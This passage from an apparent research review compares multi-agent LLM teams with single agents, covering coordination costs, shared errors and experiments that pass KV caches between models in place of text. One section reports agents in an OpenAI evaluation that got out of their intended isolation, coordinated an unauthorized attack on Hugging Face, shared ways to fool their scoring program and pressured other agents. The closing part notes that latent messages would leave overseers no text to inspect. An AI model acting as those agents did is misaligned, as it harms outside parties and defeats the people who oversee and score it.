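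The financial questions divide easily. One agent can read the news about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent asked to make a stone wall took three turns to look up the recipe, put the stone in place and craft the wall. A centralized team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary work.

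Kim and colleagues call the overhead of working this way a "coordination tax". A single agent has everything it has seen in one context, but team members have to compress what they know into messages, which lose detail and use up tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralized team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Spread evenly, the average budget of 4,800 tokens would give a single agent about 670 tokens per turn, a centralized team about 170 and a hybrid team about 110, so team members could reason much less at each turn.

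The last two columns of the table also show what communication was worth. Centralized teams beat independent teams on five of the six sets of tasks, so once the work was divided, it usually paid to let the agents communicate. On most tasks it was better still not to divide the work. (The independent teams are a weak comparison, because the program that joined their answers did not compare them or take a vote.)

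Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the runs how much errors multiply as they spread through a team. The factor was highest, at 17.2, for independent teams, whose agents never communicate. It was 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized ones. The factor measures extra computation, not wrong answers. The share of tasks that teams failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other aspects of coordination, error amplification no longer helped to predict performance.

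They also fitted a formula for predicting how well a given team will do. It accounts for about 37% of the variation in performance among combinations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the measurements of coordination added very little. The full formula picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations left out, but those came from the same six sets of tasks used in the fitting. Success rates on a new kind of task were much harder to predict.

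The paper's practical rule is that extra agents tend to do harm when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule held for 94% of model-task combinations on the bug-fixing and command-line benchmarks. However, the term that represents it in the formula is not statistically significant in a stricter test that accounts for there being only six benchmarks. If the rule is right, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though people may then give teams harder ones.

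### Discussing a question or answering it again

Five agents working on a question use roughly five times as much computation as one, so a team may beat a single attempt just because it had more attempts. A fairer comparison is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question many times and the most common answer is used as the result. These attempts never communicate, so any advantage a team has over them with the same amount of computation must come from how its members work together.

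*PACE* (2026) compiles 318 comparisons from five studies that tested teams against both a single attempt and repeated sampling. In 279 of them, the team's margin was smaller against repeated sampling than against a single attempt. In 53, the team beat the single attempt but not repeated sampling. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, tested teams that software had designed automatically. These teams consistently did worse than self-consistency while costing up to ten times as much, and much of their added structure served no useful purpose.

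Structured teams have also struggled to beat a single agent with an equal budget. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports that optimizing a single agent raised its score by 9.7 percentage points, while optimizing a three-role team raised its score by 11.2, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied the single agent, at 73.9%.

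Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason, based on a result called the data processing inequality. Suppose one agent reads some documents and writes a message about them for another agent, which has to answer a question. Then

I(answer; message) ≤ I(answer; documents)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first agent wrote the message from the documents, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than they do, and it usually contains less. An agent that reads all the documents is therefore at least as well informed as one that relies on another agent's summary.

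This argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models can miss things in a long input, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when that happens, or when the teams get more computation. They tested the theory on three model families, using questions that require linking several facts, and concluded that extra computation and context effects explain many of the reported advantages of teams.

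Their argument also holds only if everything fits into one context. If every Google employee wrote a 1,000-word report, for example, the total would be 200 million words, far more than current models can take in at once. A firm of that size would have to divide the reading, regardless of results on short benchmark questions. The equal-budget studies do show that discussion seldom helps when every agent could have seen the same material.

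Some evidence favors teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared two kinds of team with self-consistency, in which one model answers a question several times and the most common answer is used. All the methods used similar amounts of compute on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Agents that debated scored 1.3 percentage points higher than self-consistency. A mixture of agents, in which several models answer and further models build on their answers, scored 2.7 points higher. Both gains are small, and the larger one comes from combining models that, unlike copies of one model, may know different things.

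### Advice from two developers

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel and then combines what they find. The company said the system beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tests. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On one set of web-search tasks, Anthropic found that token use alone accounted for 80% of the differences in performance. Much of a team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens.

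In its essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives the example of agents building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. One agent builds a background that looks like a Super Mario game, another builds a bird that doesn't move like the original, and a third has to combine the two. The first two follow their instructions, but each makes small decisions that nobody has written down, and those decisions don't fit together. Cognition recommends having one agent do the work in a single continuous context, and says that agents who do share work should see each other's full records, not just messages.

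Sharing full records would be a much wider channel, but the receiving agent would have to read everything its colleagues had done, so the burden would move from writing to reading. The two companies also disagree less than a reader might expect from the titles. Anthropic warned that its approach works poorly for tasks with many dependencies, such as most coding. Both accounts come from companies describing their own products, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked its figure of 90.2%. Still, the accounts fit the controlled tests, in which teams did well at financial research but slightly worse than single agents at fixing software.

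### What goes wrong between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways teams of AI agents fail. Experts read about 150 records of agent teams, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and listed 14 kinds of failure. An AI model then used the list to label 1,642 records from seven team designs. By its labels, 44.2% of the failures came from the design of the system (such as repeating steps or failing to recognize when to stop), 32.3% from agents working at cross-purposes, and 23.5% from poor checking of the result.

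More bandwidth would have prevented few of these failures. Agents withheld information in 0.85% of them, ignored what another agent said in 1.9%, and failed to ask for clarification in 6.8%, a total of just under 10%. The category of agents at cross-purposes also includes cases in which one agent reasons correctly and then does something else (13.2%), which have little to do with communication.

In one failure caused by withheld information, a supervising agent told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The second agent had read the app's instructions, which said that the username was a phone number. It tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the two repeated the attempt until the task failed. A ten-word message would have solved the problem and needed very little bandwidth, but the second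 agent would have had to realize that the supervisor didn't know the username was a phone number.

Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev, a team of agents that play the staff of a software company, without changing its model or communication channels. Ensuring that the agent playing the chief executive had the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%, and adding a check of whether the program met its overall purpose raised it by 15.6%. They suspect better models alone won't remove such failures, since organizations of very capable people also fail when they are badly structured.

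Most of those records came from GPT-4o and other old models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram et al., 2026) studied much newer ones, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in more than 2,500 runs. Each agent had private documents and tools and acted for a different person or organization. Some agents shared a goal, and others negotiated against each other. They could look each other up in a directory and send messages.

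Whether agents contacted each other depended mainly on the wording of the task. If the task named the colleague who held a missing document, they asked for it. If it didn't, they often contacted nobody and worked around the gap. In one legal case, an agent reported that it hadn't reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, although another agent in its directory had the report. The weaker sellers at the American call centre also failed to ask colleagues who could have helped them, some because they found asking intimidating. The agents had no such fear, so removing it isn't enough to make team members ask.

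Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent, unprompted, went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one group, an agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages another way. The others accepted this and stopped trying. Changing the messaging system had no consistent effect on the results.

The study shows that these failures occur in current models, but not how common they are. Some may be limited to agents with different employers. A single firm might instruct its agents to consult each other, and could use software to compare their records automatically.

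### Larger teams

Most of these teams had fewer than ten members. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight web-development tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents, all running the same model. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total tokens rose throughout.

Wu and colleagues call about eight agents the most efficient size because tokens per agent were lowest there, but that measure is a poor guide to how large a team should be. Suppose one agent needs 100,000 tokens to build a website and a team of eight needs 400,000. The team uses half as many tokens per agent but four times as many in total. The extra tokens could be worthwhile if the team finished sooner or did better work, which this part of the study did not measure. The rise in tokens per agent beyond about eight members is more informative, because it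 means that total token use grew faster than the team did. One possible reason is that the number of pairs of agents also grows faster than the team, from 28 pairs among 8 agents to 496 among 32.

Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. Their formula predicts about 69 turns for a task with 6 agents and 157 with 10, compared with 7.2 for an agent alone. They fitted it to averages from much smaller teams, so the larger predictions are extrapolations. They also point out that agents may be able to avoid some of this overhead by exchanging internal states instead of text.

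### A thousand agents on a message board

In July 2026, a far larger group formed without anyone planning it, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to leave messages that others could read. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records.

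According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks, so they shared an interest in learning how to fool the program that scored them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal OpenAI model, so the attack was close to a natural test of what many copies of one model can do together through text.

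Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another when they used the same equipment.

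The group also had troubles familiar from human organizations, even though its agents were copies with identical weights. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Some experiments could ruin the chances of whichever agent ran them, so the coordinator appointed recruiters to persuade agents with little of their budget left to volunteer. The recruiters sometimes put these agents under considerable pressure.

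The figures aren't evidence that the agents acted as a single mind. The 1,200 agents on the board were at most 6% of those launched, assuming "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, though many of the rest may never have found the board. Participants contributed an average of about 58 messages and files each over five days. The main coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

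The agents were more united at the height of the attack, when over 90% of the 533 then active on the board quickly joined in. Hundreds dropped other projects to do so, much as people in well-connected laboratory groups converged on one solution. Communication may only partly explain this. Copies of one model tend to react to the same message in the same way, and an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents.

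Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material because there was far too much for people to read. They also warn that this analysis may have made the group's work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Adding people to a committee helps partly because they make different mistakes, but AI models' mistakes seem to differ less. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

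Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions that all 37 models it tested got wrong. All 37 gave the same wrong answer to one of these questions, and 36 of the 37 gave the same wrong answer to each of six others.

The comparison with random guessing somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would choose them too. These figures also come from different models, whereas an automated firm might run on copies of one model. The closest to copies in the first dataset are two Meta models, one of which extends the other to handle images. They chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues also cite research showing that the programs one model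 writes for a task vary less than those in its training data, even when the model runs with more randomness.

An error is hardest to catch when every agent makes it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models fail together by taking the questions that at least one model gets wrong and calculating the share on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose two models answer 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 12, and on 8 of those they give the same wrong answer. At least one model is wrong on 28 questions. Comparing the answers reveals a disagreement on 20 of these but not on the other 8, so the ratio is 8 out of 28.

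A simple calculation shows how shared errors limit a team. Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions correctly, and a team decides by majority vote. If the members' errors are independent, a large enough team will almost always be right. Now suppose instead that 20% of the questions rest on a misconception in the weights, so every copy gets them wrong in the same way. On the rest, each copy is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. A single copy still answers 70% of all questions correctly (0.8 × 87.5%), but voting helps much less:

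| Copies voting | Independent errors | Two-thirds of errors shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

More bandwidth between the copies would not raise the 80% limit, because no copy has the correct belief to pass on. Discussion can also eliminate a correct answer that only one member has. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticized each other's views until a correct minority view disappeared.

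Shared errors also weaken checking. When Kim, Garg and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, the marking models overrated those less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. In Patel's firm of copies, every level would have the original's blind spots.

The most accurate models make the most similar errors, which limits the benefit of combining different models in a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on the web-search tasks. Centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member.

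Copies of a model can still help each other a great deal when they have different information. The agents in the financial tasks could do so even if they ran on the same weights, because one had read the news and another the company's filings. Similarly, a copy that runs a program and finds that it crashes can correct another copy that confidently predicted it would work, even though it would have made the same prediction before the test. The other copies benefit from such evidence only if they receive it and act on it.

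## Experiments in which AI models pass internal state instead of text

When an AI agent writes to another agent, it converts its working state into tokens, and the receiver computes its own working state from them. Some experimental systems skip both steps by passing the KV cache directly. These systems are the closest current AI comes to the direct communication in Patel's automated firm, so they are a good way to test whether more bandwidth makes the receiver better at its task.

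### How one model uses another's cache

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, it computes three vectors from the token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result:

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the current token's query, kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value of token j, d is the number of entries in each key, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The model reuses these keys and values when it processes later tokens, so it stores them in the KV cache.

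Suppose one copy of a 36-layer model has read a 1,000-token contract, and a second copy has a 20-token question about it. The first copy's cache holds keys and values for all 1,000 tokens in every layer. When the second copy processes the question, it computes keys and values for its own 20 tokens in layer 1, and the software places the first copy's layer-1 keys and values in front of them. The question's queries can now match any of the 1,020 tokens, so information about the contract enters the layer's output. That output goes to layer 2, where the software adds the first copy's layer-2 keys and values, and the process repeats through layer 36. The second copy then answers much as if it had read the contract.

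The sender's and receiver's layers have to correspond, because training fits each layer's queries to that layer's keys. The transfer doesn't change the receiver's weights, so the transferred state lasts only as long as the receiver's context.

### A huge message that may contain nothing new

Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears in several of these experiments. It has 36 layers, each with 8 "KV heads" that store separate keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. The cache for a single token is therefore

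36 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

That is 144 kibibytes, which matches the figure in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026). Identifying the token takes only about 17 bits, since the model's vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens and log₂ 152,000 is 17.2. The cache entry takes 1.2 million bits, nearly 70,000 times as many.

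However, the text and the weights completely determine the cache. The cache for the 1,000-token contract takes up 147 megabytes and the tokens about 2 kilobytes, but a receiver with the same weights can compute the cache by reading the tokens. Sending the cache therefore saves the receiver computation but gives it no additional information.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove something close to this for their own system, LatentMAS, and present it as an advantage. Their theorem states that an agent given another agent's cache produces the same output as if it had received that agent's output directly. They call the transfer lossless, which is fair, but the theorem also means that receiving the cache is no better than receiving the output itself.

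A cache can give the receiver new information if it covers a document the receiver hasn't seen, or reasoning the sender never wrote down. But the unwritten reasoning may add less than it seems to, because the intermediate agents in LatentMAS make no random choices as they reason, so a copy of the sender with the same input could work through the same steps itself. The sender then contributes computation rather than information. That can still be valuable, as a colleague's worked solution is to someone who could have found it alone.

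### LatentMAS

A model normally turns the vector from its final layer into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks one token, and starts the next step from that token. Picking a token discards most of what was in the vector. LatentMAS instead multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, so that it resembles the vectors the first layer normally receives, and feeds it back in. Each of these latent steps adds keys and values to the agent's cache. After at most 80 steps, the agent passes its whole cache to the next agent, and only the last agent writes text. The method needs no extra training.

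Zou and colleagues tried two arrangements. In one, four copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the other, three agents specializing in code, mathematics and science work separately, and a fourth combines their results.

They calculate that latent steps can be 235 to 471 times more efficient than text, depending on the size of the model. The calculation assumes that the final vector is a combination of independent features, as many as the vector has numbers, and that each feature is either absent, positive or negative. Qwen3-8B's vector has 4,096 numbers, so it could be in any of 3⁴⁰⁹⁶ states. The number of tokens needed to distinguish that many states is

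4,096 × log₂ 3 / log₂ 152,000 ≈ 377

This figure is the vector's capacity if every combination of features is possible and meaningful. It doesn't measure how many combinations the receiver can tell apart. Measuring the scratched toe more finely raised the number of bits in much the same way.

The measured gains are far smaller. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy, 70.8 to 83.7% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed. The 14.6% is an average gain over a single agent, whereas the savings in tokens and time are relative to a team that communicates in text. Compared with the text team, accuracy rose by an average of 2.8% in the four-role arrangement and 4.6% with the experts. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B in the four-role arrangement:

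| Benchmark | Single agent | Text team | LatentMAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 91.0% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% |
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |

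Most of LatentMAS's improvement over a single agent comes from having four agents work on the question, whatever channel they use. On the medical questions, the text team gained 22.0 points over the single agent, and LatentMAS gained 22.3. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, LatentMAS's gain over the text team amounts to one problem. The time saving is much clearer. A run on the medical questions took 1,923 seconds with the text team and 928 with LatentMAS, although the single agent needed only 476.

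Zou and colleagues also tried a team that reasoned in text but passed caches instead of text messages. It scored 90.1% on GSM8K, 68.0% on MBPP+ and 71.2% on MedQA, all lower than the all-text team's scores in the table. If the other settings were the same, changing the channel made this team worse. This is surprising because their theorem implies that the cache should be as good as the text. One possible reason is that a cache contains everything the sender has read, including its own role instructions, whereas a text message contains only what the sender wrote.

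Another group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), got much worse results for LatentMAS. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* compares LatentMAS and the group's own competing system with text teams on seven benchmarks. The text team beat LatentMAS on all seven with both of the Qwen3 models tested. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 76.6% as a text team and 46.6% with LatentMAS. The text team in the original LatentMAS experiments had scored only 53.3% with the same model and the same limit on output length, so the result depends heavily on how well researchers set up the text team. LatentMAS was still usually faster. On one easy benchmark, it took 4.6 seconds per question, compared with 21.9 for the text team.

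### Caches between different models, and parts of caches

LatentMAS connects exact copies, but many of the workers in Patel's firm would be specialized models with different weights. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect models that may differ in size, number of layers and even how they split text into tokens. Both models read the same question. A small network called a fuser then converts the sender's keys and values and adds them to the receiver's:

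new cache = receiver's cache + fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

This happens separately in each layer, where a gate controls whether anything is added. Fu and colleagues train the fuser on 500,000 examples and leave both models unchanged.

The receiver in the main experiments was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Its average accuracy on four benchmarks was 3.1 to 5.4 points higher with the sender's converted cache than with an analysis the sender wrote in text, depending on the sender. Converting the cache was also faster than writing text. In one pairing, the conversion took 0.09 seconds, while the sender took 1.3 seconds to write an 80-token message.

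Little of this gain seems to come from what the other model knows. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the receiver scored 37.0% alone, 48.0% with a different model as sender, and 46.4% with a copy of itself as sender. About 9.4 of the 11 points therefore came without any outside knowledge. Training the receiver further with no sender raised its score to 41.5%, which explains part of that improvement. The conversion also loses a lot of information. When the converted cache replaced the receiver's own cache instead of adding to it, accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

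In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) use two copies of a model, or two differently trained versions of it. The sender reads a document and passes the cache from some of its layers to the receiver, which is given only the question. The layers are chosen based on how strongly the question's tokens attend to the document there, with a preference for middle layers. This choice matters a good deal. When 30% of layers were picked at random instead, one pair of Llama models did no better on most tasks than with no communication.

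The same pair answered questions from HotpotQA, which require linking facts from several articles. The score measures overlap with the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1:

| What the receiver got | Score |
| --- | --- |
| The question only | 0.23 |
| Text messages from the sender | 0.43 |
| Caches from 30% of layers | 0.46 |
| Caches from 70% of layers | 0.65 |
| The document itself | 0.73 |

Text did badly because the sender didn't know the question and had to guess which facts to write down. With the cache, the receiver could look up whatever it needed. This advantage of a wide channel would help a manager who can't tell in advance which sentence in a thousand reports matters. But sending the document has the same advantage, scored higher in this experiment and takes far fewer bits. The cache saves the receiver from having to read the document, and Shi and colleagues put the total saving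 in computation at 2.5 to 6 times.

### Swapping in the wrong cache

A team may score higher with caches than without them even if the receiver doesn't use their contents. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving the receiver the cache from a different question and leaving everything else the same. If the receiver relies on what the sender worked out about the question at hand, the swap should lower its accuracy. They also tried caches of zeros and caches of random numbers with the same average and spread as the real ones.

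In one set of tests, the receiver couldn't answer without the sender. For each question, software generated four facts of the form "X keeps signal word Y", where X and Y were random seven-letter strings. The sender saw all four facts, while the receiver saw only a question asking which of four strings kept a given signal word. The strings were new every time, so neither copy could have learned the answer in training.

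With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs when it was given the sender's cache for the same question. When the sender had instead read four irrelevant facts in the same format, accuracy was 23 to 25%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy fell to 11% with the cache from another question, because the receiver often used the wrong facts. In about 64% of cases, it chose the option that would have been right for the other question. The matching cache also gave much higher accuracy than the other caches in four more models from three families, though one model reached only about 85%. Putting the facts into short paragraphs instead of lists made no difference.

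Cheng and colleagues then made the same swap on ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the whole question and can solve it alone. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% with either the right or the wrong cache. On MedQA, it scored 75.2% with the right cache and 74.8% with the wrong one.

They used a statistical test that can show a difference is small, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there isn't one. They set the limit at 2.8 points because that was the average gain over text teams reported for LatentMAS. In all seven combinations of a Qwen3 model and a benchmark, having the right cache made less difference than that, though one combination showed a real advantage of 1.5 points. With Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, they found no advantage but couldn't confirm that any difference was below the limit.

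The receiver did depend on having some sort of usable cache. Random caches left it with almost no correct answers. On MedQA, a cache of zeros cost it 14.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the cache from another question. An experiment that compared only the real cache with zeros would have credited communication with the whole 14.7. (The zeros may also do harm of their own, so another question's cache isn't necessarily helping.)

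The benchmark results probably make the sender look less useful than it is. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from training sets, so the models may have seen them before, and Qwen3-8B got 94 to 97% of them right, which left little room for improvement. MedQA left much more room, but the right cache made no detectable difference there either.

### Three systems, three results

Cheng and colleagues ran the private-facts test on KVComm and Cache-to-Cache as well. Each percentage below covers 1,500 answers by Qwen3-8B as the receiver:

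| Cache received | LatentMAS | KVComm | Cache-to-Cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the matching question | 100% | 32% | 23% |
| From a different question | 11% | 23% | 23% |
| From irrelevant facts | 24% | 24% | 21% |
| Filled with zeros | 2% | 24% | 6% |

LatentMAS delivered the facts to the receiving model every time, KVComm did so occasionally, and Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of doing so. When the receiving model had the facts as text in its own prompt, it answered almost every question correctly in all three set-ups.

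The results for KVComm and Cache-to-Cache apply only to the versions tested. KVComm sent 11 of 36 layers, and Qwen models seem to need more than that. In Shi and colleagues' own experiments, a pair based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.13 on HotpotQA without communicating, 0.02 with 30% of layers sent, and 0.41 with 70%. Cache-to-Cache may have failed because both models always read the same text during training, so the fuser never had to carry a fact that only one of them had seen. Training a new fuser on such facts would test this explanation.

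The channel had more than enough capacity. The four facts contain 56 random letters, or at most about 260 bits. KVComm's 11 layers hold about 360,000 bits for every token the sender had read, but the score with them was only 9 points higher than with the wrong cache. A wide channel helps if the receiver needs something the sender has and can use it in the form in which it arrives.

In a firm, copies doing different jobs would often need information from each other, because they know different things. Most of the published gains, however, come from tests such as four copies working on one exam question, where no copy has information the others lack. The audit does not show that caches work better than text when copies do need each other's information, and Cheng and colleagues say they offer no verdict on that. A written message containing the four facts would presumably have worked just as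 well.

### Sending less

Suppose the thousand weekly reports from the earlier example went to a manager running on Qwen3-8B. At 1.3 tokens per word, their million words would make a cache of about 190 gigabytes. Sending the cache over a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second would take over four hours, compared with about half a second for the uncompressed text. Connections between chips in a data centre are much faster, and the transfer would take less than half a second at the 450 gigabytes per second available to Rossi and colleagues. But the receiving model would then have to keep the whole cache in memory and search through it for every token it wrote.

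Rossi and colleagues ran into this problem with far less text. In their tests, three agents read different Wikipedia articles, at least 40,000 tokens each, and a fourth answered a question that needed facts from several of them, such as the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. With Qwen3-8B, the three full caches left the fourth agent too little room to write its answer on any task. The agents had divided up the reading because it was too much for one context, and sending full caches put it all back into one. Absorption therefore limits AI receivers too, even when the agents don't communicate in text.

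In the proposed remedy, CacheBack, the receiver first gives each sender a question. The sender finds the parts of its material that the question's tokens attend to most, and sends only those. Averaging attention over the whole question would give a low score to a passage that matters to only one word, so the method gives extra weight to passages where attention is concentrated.

On 50 questions, CacheBack raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 40.7% with text reports to 55.3% and cut the median time from 612 seconds to 192, while dropping three-quarters of the material. Accuracy gains across four model families ranged from 7.3 to 20.7 percentage points. These figures use the most accurate setting for each family, so they probably overstate the benefit somewhat.

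CacheBack sends one input vector per selected token, rather than keys and values from every layer, and the receiver processes these tokens itself. Rossi and colleagues say the sender could transmit the plain token instead for anything that came from the source text. The method is therefore close to quoting the relevant passages instead of writing a report about them. Its advantage over text seems to come mostly from selecting the right material and not having to write, as it did for the Manchester call handlers who told a colleague only the important points.

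Zhang and colleagues reduced the cache differently, by sending only one layer. To choose the layer, they ran the last agent with the full cache and recorded its final vectors, then repeated the run with one layer's cache at a time and picked the layer that changed those vectors least. This method reduced the amount sent by a factor of 28 to 36. It also scored higher than LatentMAS on all seven benchmarks with all three models, by as much as 23.3 points on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B. Sending more layers generally made the results worse.

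They suggest that one layer filters out redundant or conflicting information. The audit points to a simpler possible explanation, which is that if the last agent can solve these problems alone, a smaller message may do better just because it interferes less. The main results don't include the obvious comparison, an agent that received no message. The last agent also tended to write more when it received one layer, nearly twice as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning.

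### Is it useful to have to write things down?

Patel argues in his footnote on discrete tokens that a narrow channel is useful because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight. He compares this to leaders who have to make people keep things simple. The tokens would not have to be words in any human language.

The experiments support part of this well, since sending less of the cache often worked better than sending all of it. But a single layer's cache is still a set of continuous vectors, so its success is not evidence for discrete tokens. The CacheBack results count against the idea that compressing leads to insight, at least when the task is to find facts. Agents that wrote reports had to decide what mattered and put it into words, and they passed on less of the needed evidence than agents that in effect quoted their sources (with Qwen3-8B, 89.5% compared with 95.8%).

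The best evidence for tokens is that text teams beat even the single-layer system in 10 of 14 comparisons with the Qwen3 models. However, the text teams also wrote more, so they may have done better because they reasoned for longer. In the experiment closest to a fair test, a team reasoned in text but passed on caches, and it did worse than the all-text team. That fits Patel's argument, although the caches and the messages differed in content as well as form.

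Discrete tokens may also keep small errors from building up. When a model picks a token, small errors in its final vector usually disappear, because slightly different vectors tend to lead to the same token. In latent reasoning, these errors carry over into the next step. Accuracy in LatentMAS peaked at around 40 to 80 latent steps and then levelled off or fell. Zou and colleagues attribute this to redundant or less useful thoughts, but accumulated errors could produce the same pattern.

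### Different checkpoints and unreadable messages

The perfect score in the audit came from two instances of one checkpoint. Shi and colleagues show that caches can still be useful between models trained differently from the same base, which is encouraging for a firm of specialists. For models with different architectures, someone has to train a converter for each pair of sender and receiver. A firm with 20 such models would need 380 converters to let every model send to every other, and Fu and colleagues describe scaling beyond pairs as an open problem. Passing caches can fail even between matching checkpoints. Cheng and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model couldn't use the caches it received from another copy of itself through LatentMAS, although Zou and colleagues had reported small gains with a model of that size and family.

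All these models already use text, so a firm could have identical copies share caches within their group and use text between groups. Departments do something similar when they use their own jargon internally and plainer language with everyone else.

A damaged or mismatched cache is also harder to notice than a bad memo, because neither the receiver nor a human observer has any text to check. In the private-facts test, the receiver usually accepted facts that belonged to a different question. A correctly delivered cache can still pass on the sender's errors. In one example from Fu and colleagues, the sender's misunderstanding led the receiver to a wrong answer.

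To make their system easier to inspect, Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context while it reasons in latent steps. They checked 100 of these texts by hand. When the team's final answer was right, 96% of the texts were correct, and when it was wrong, 90% contained errors. The text is therefore a useful warning sign, but not a translation of the cache. A hard problem may cause unrelated mistakes in the text and the latent reasoning, which would produce the same agreement. Writing the extra text also takes up much of the time saved by latent reasoning.

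Without a written record, it would be hard to find out later what a group of agents had done. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could trace assignments from one agent to another because the agents had written them down. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, the investigators would have had to work out what each cache meant before they could find out who had given the orders.

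## Copying skills and merging what separate copies have learned

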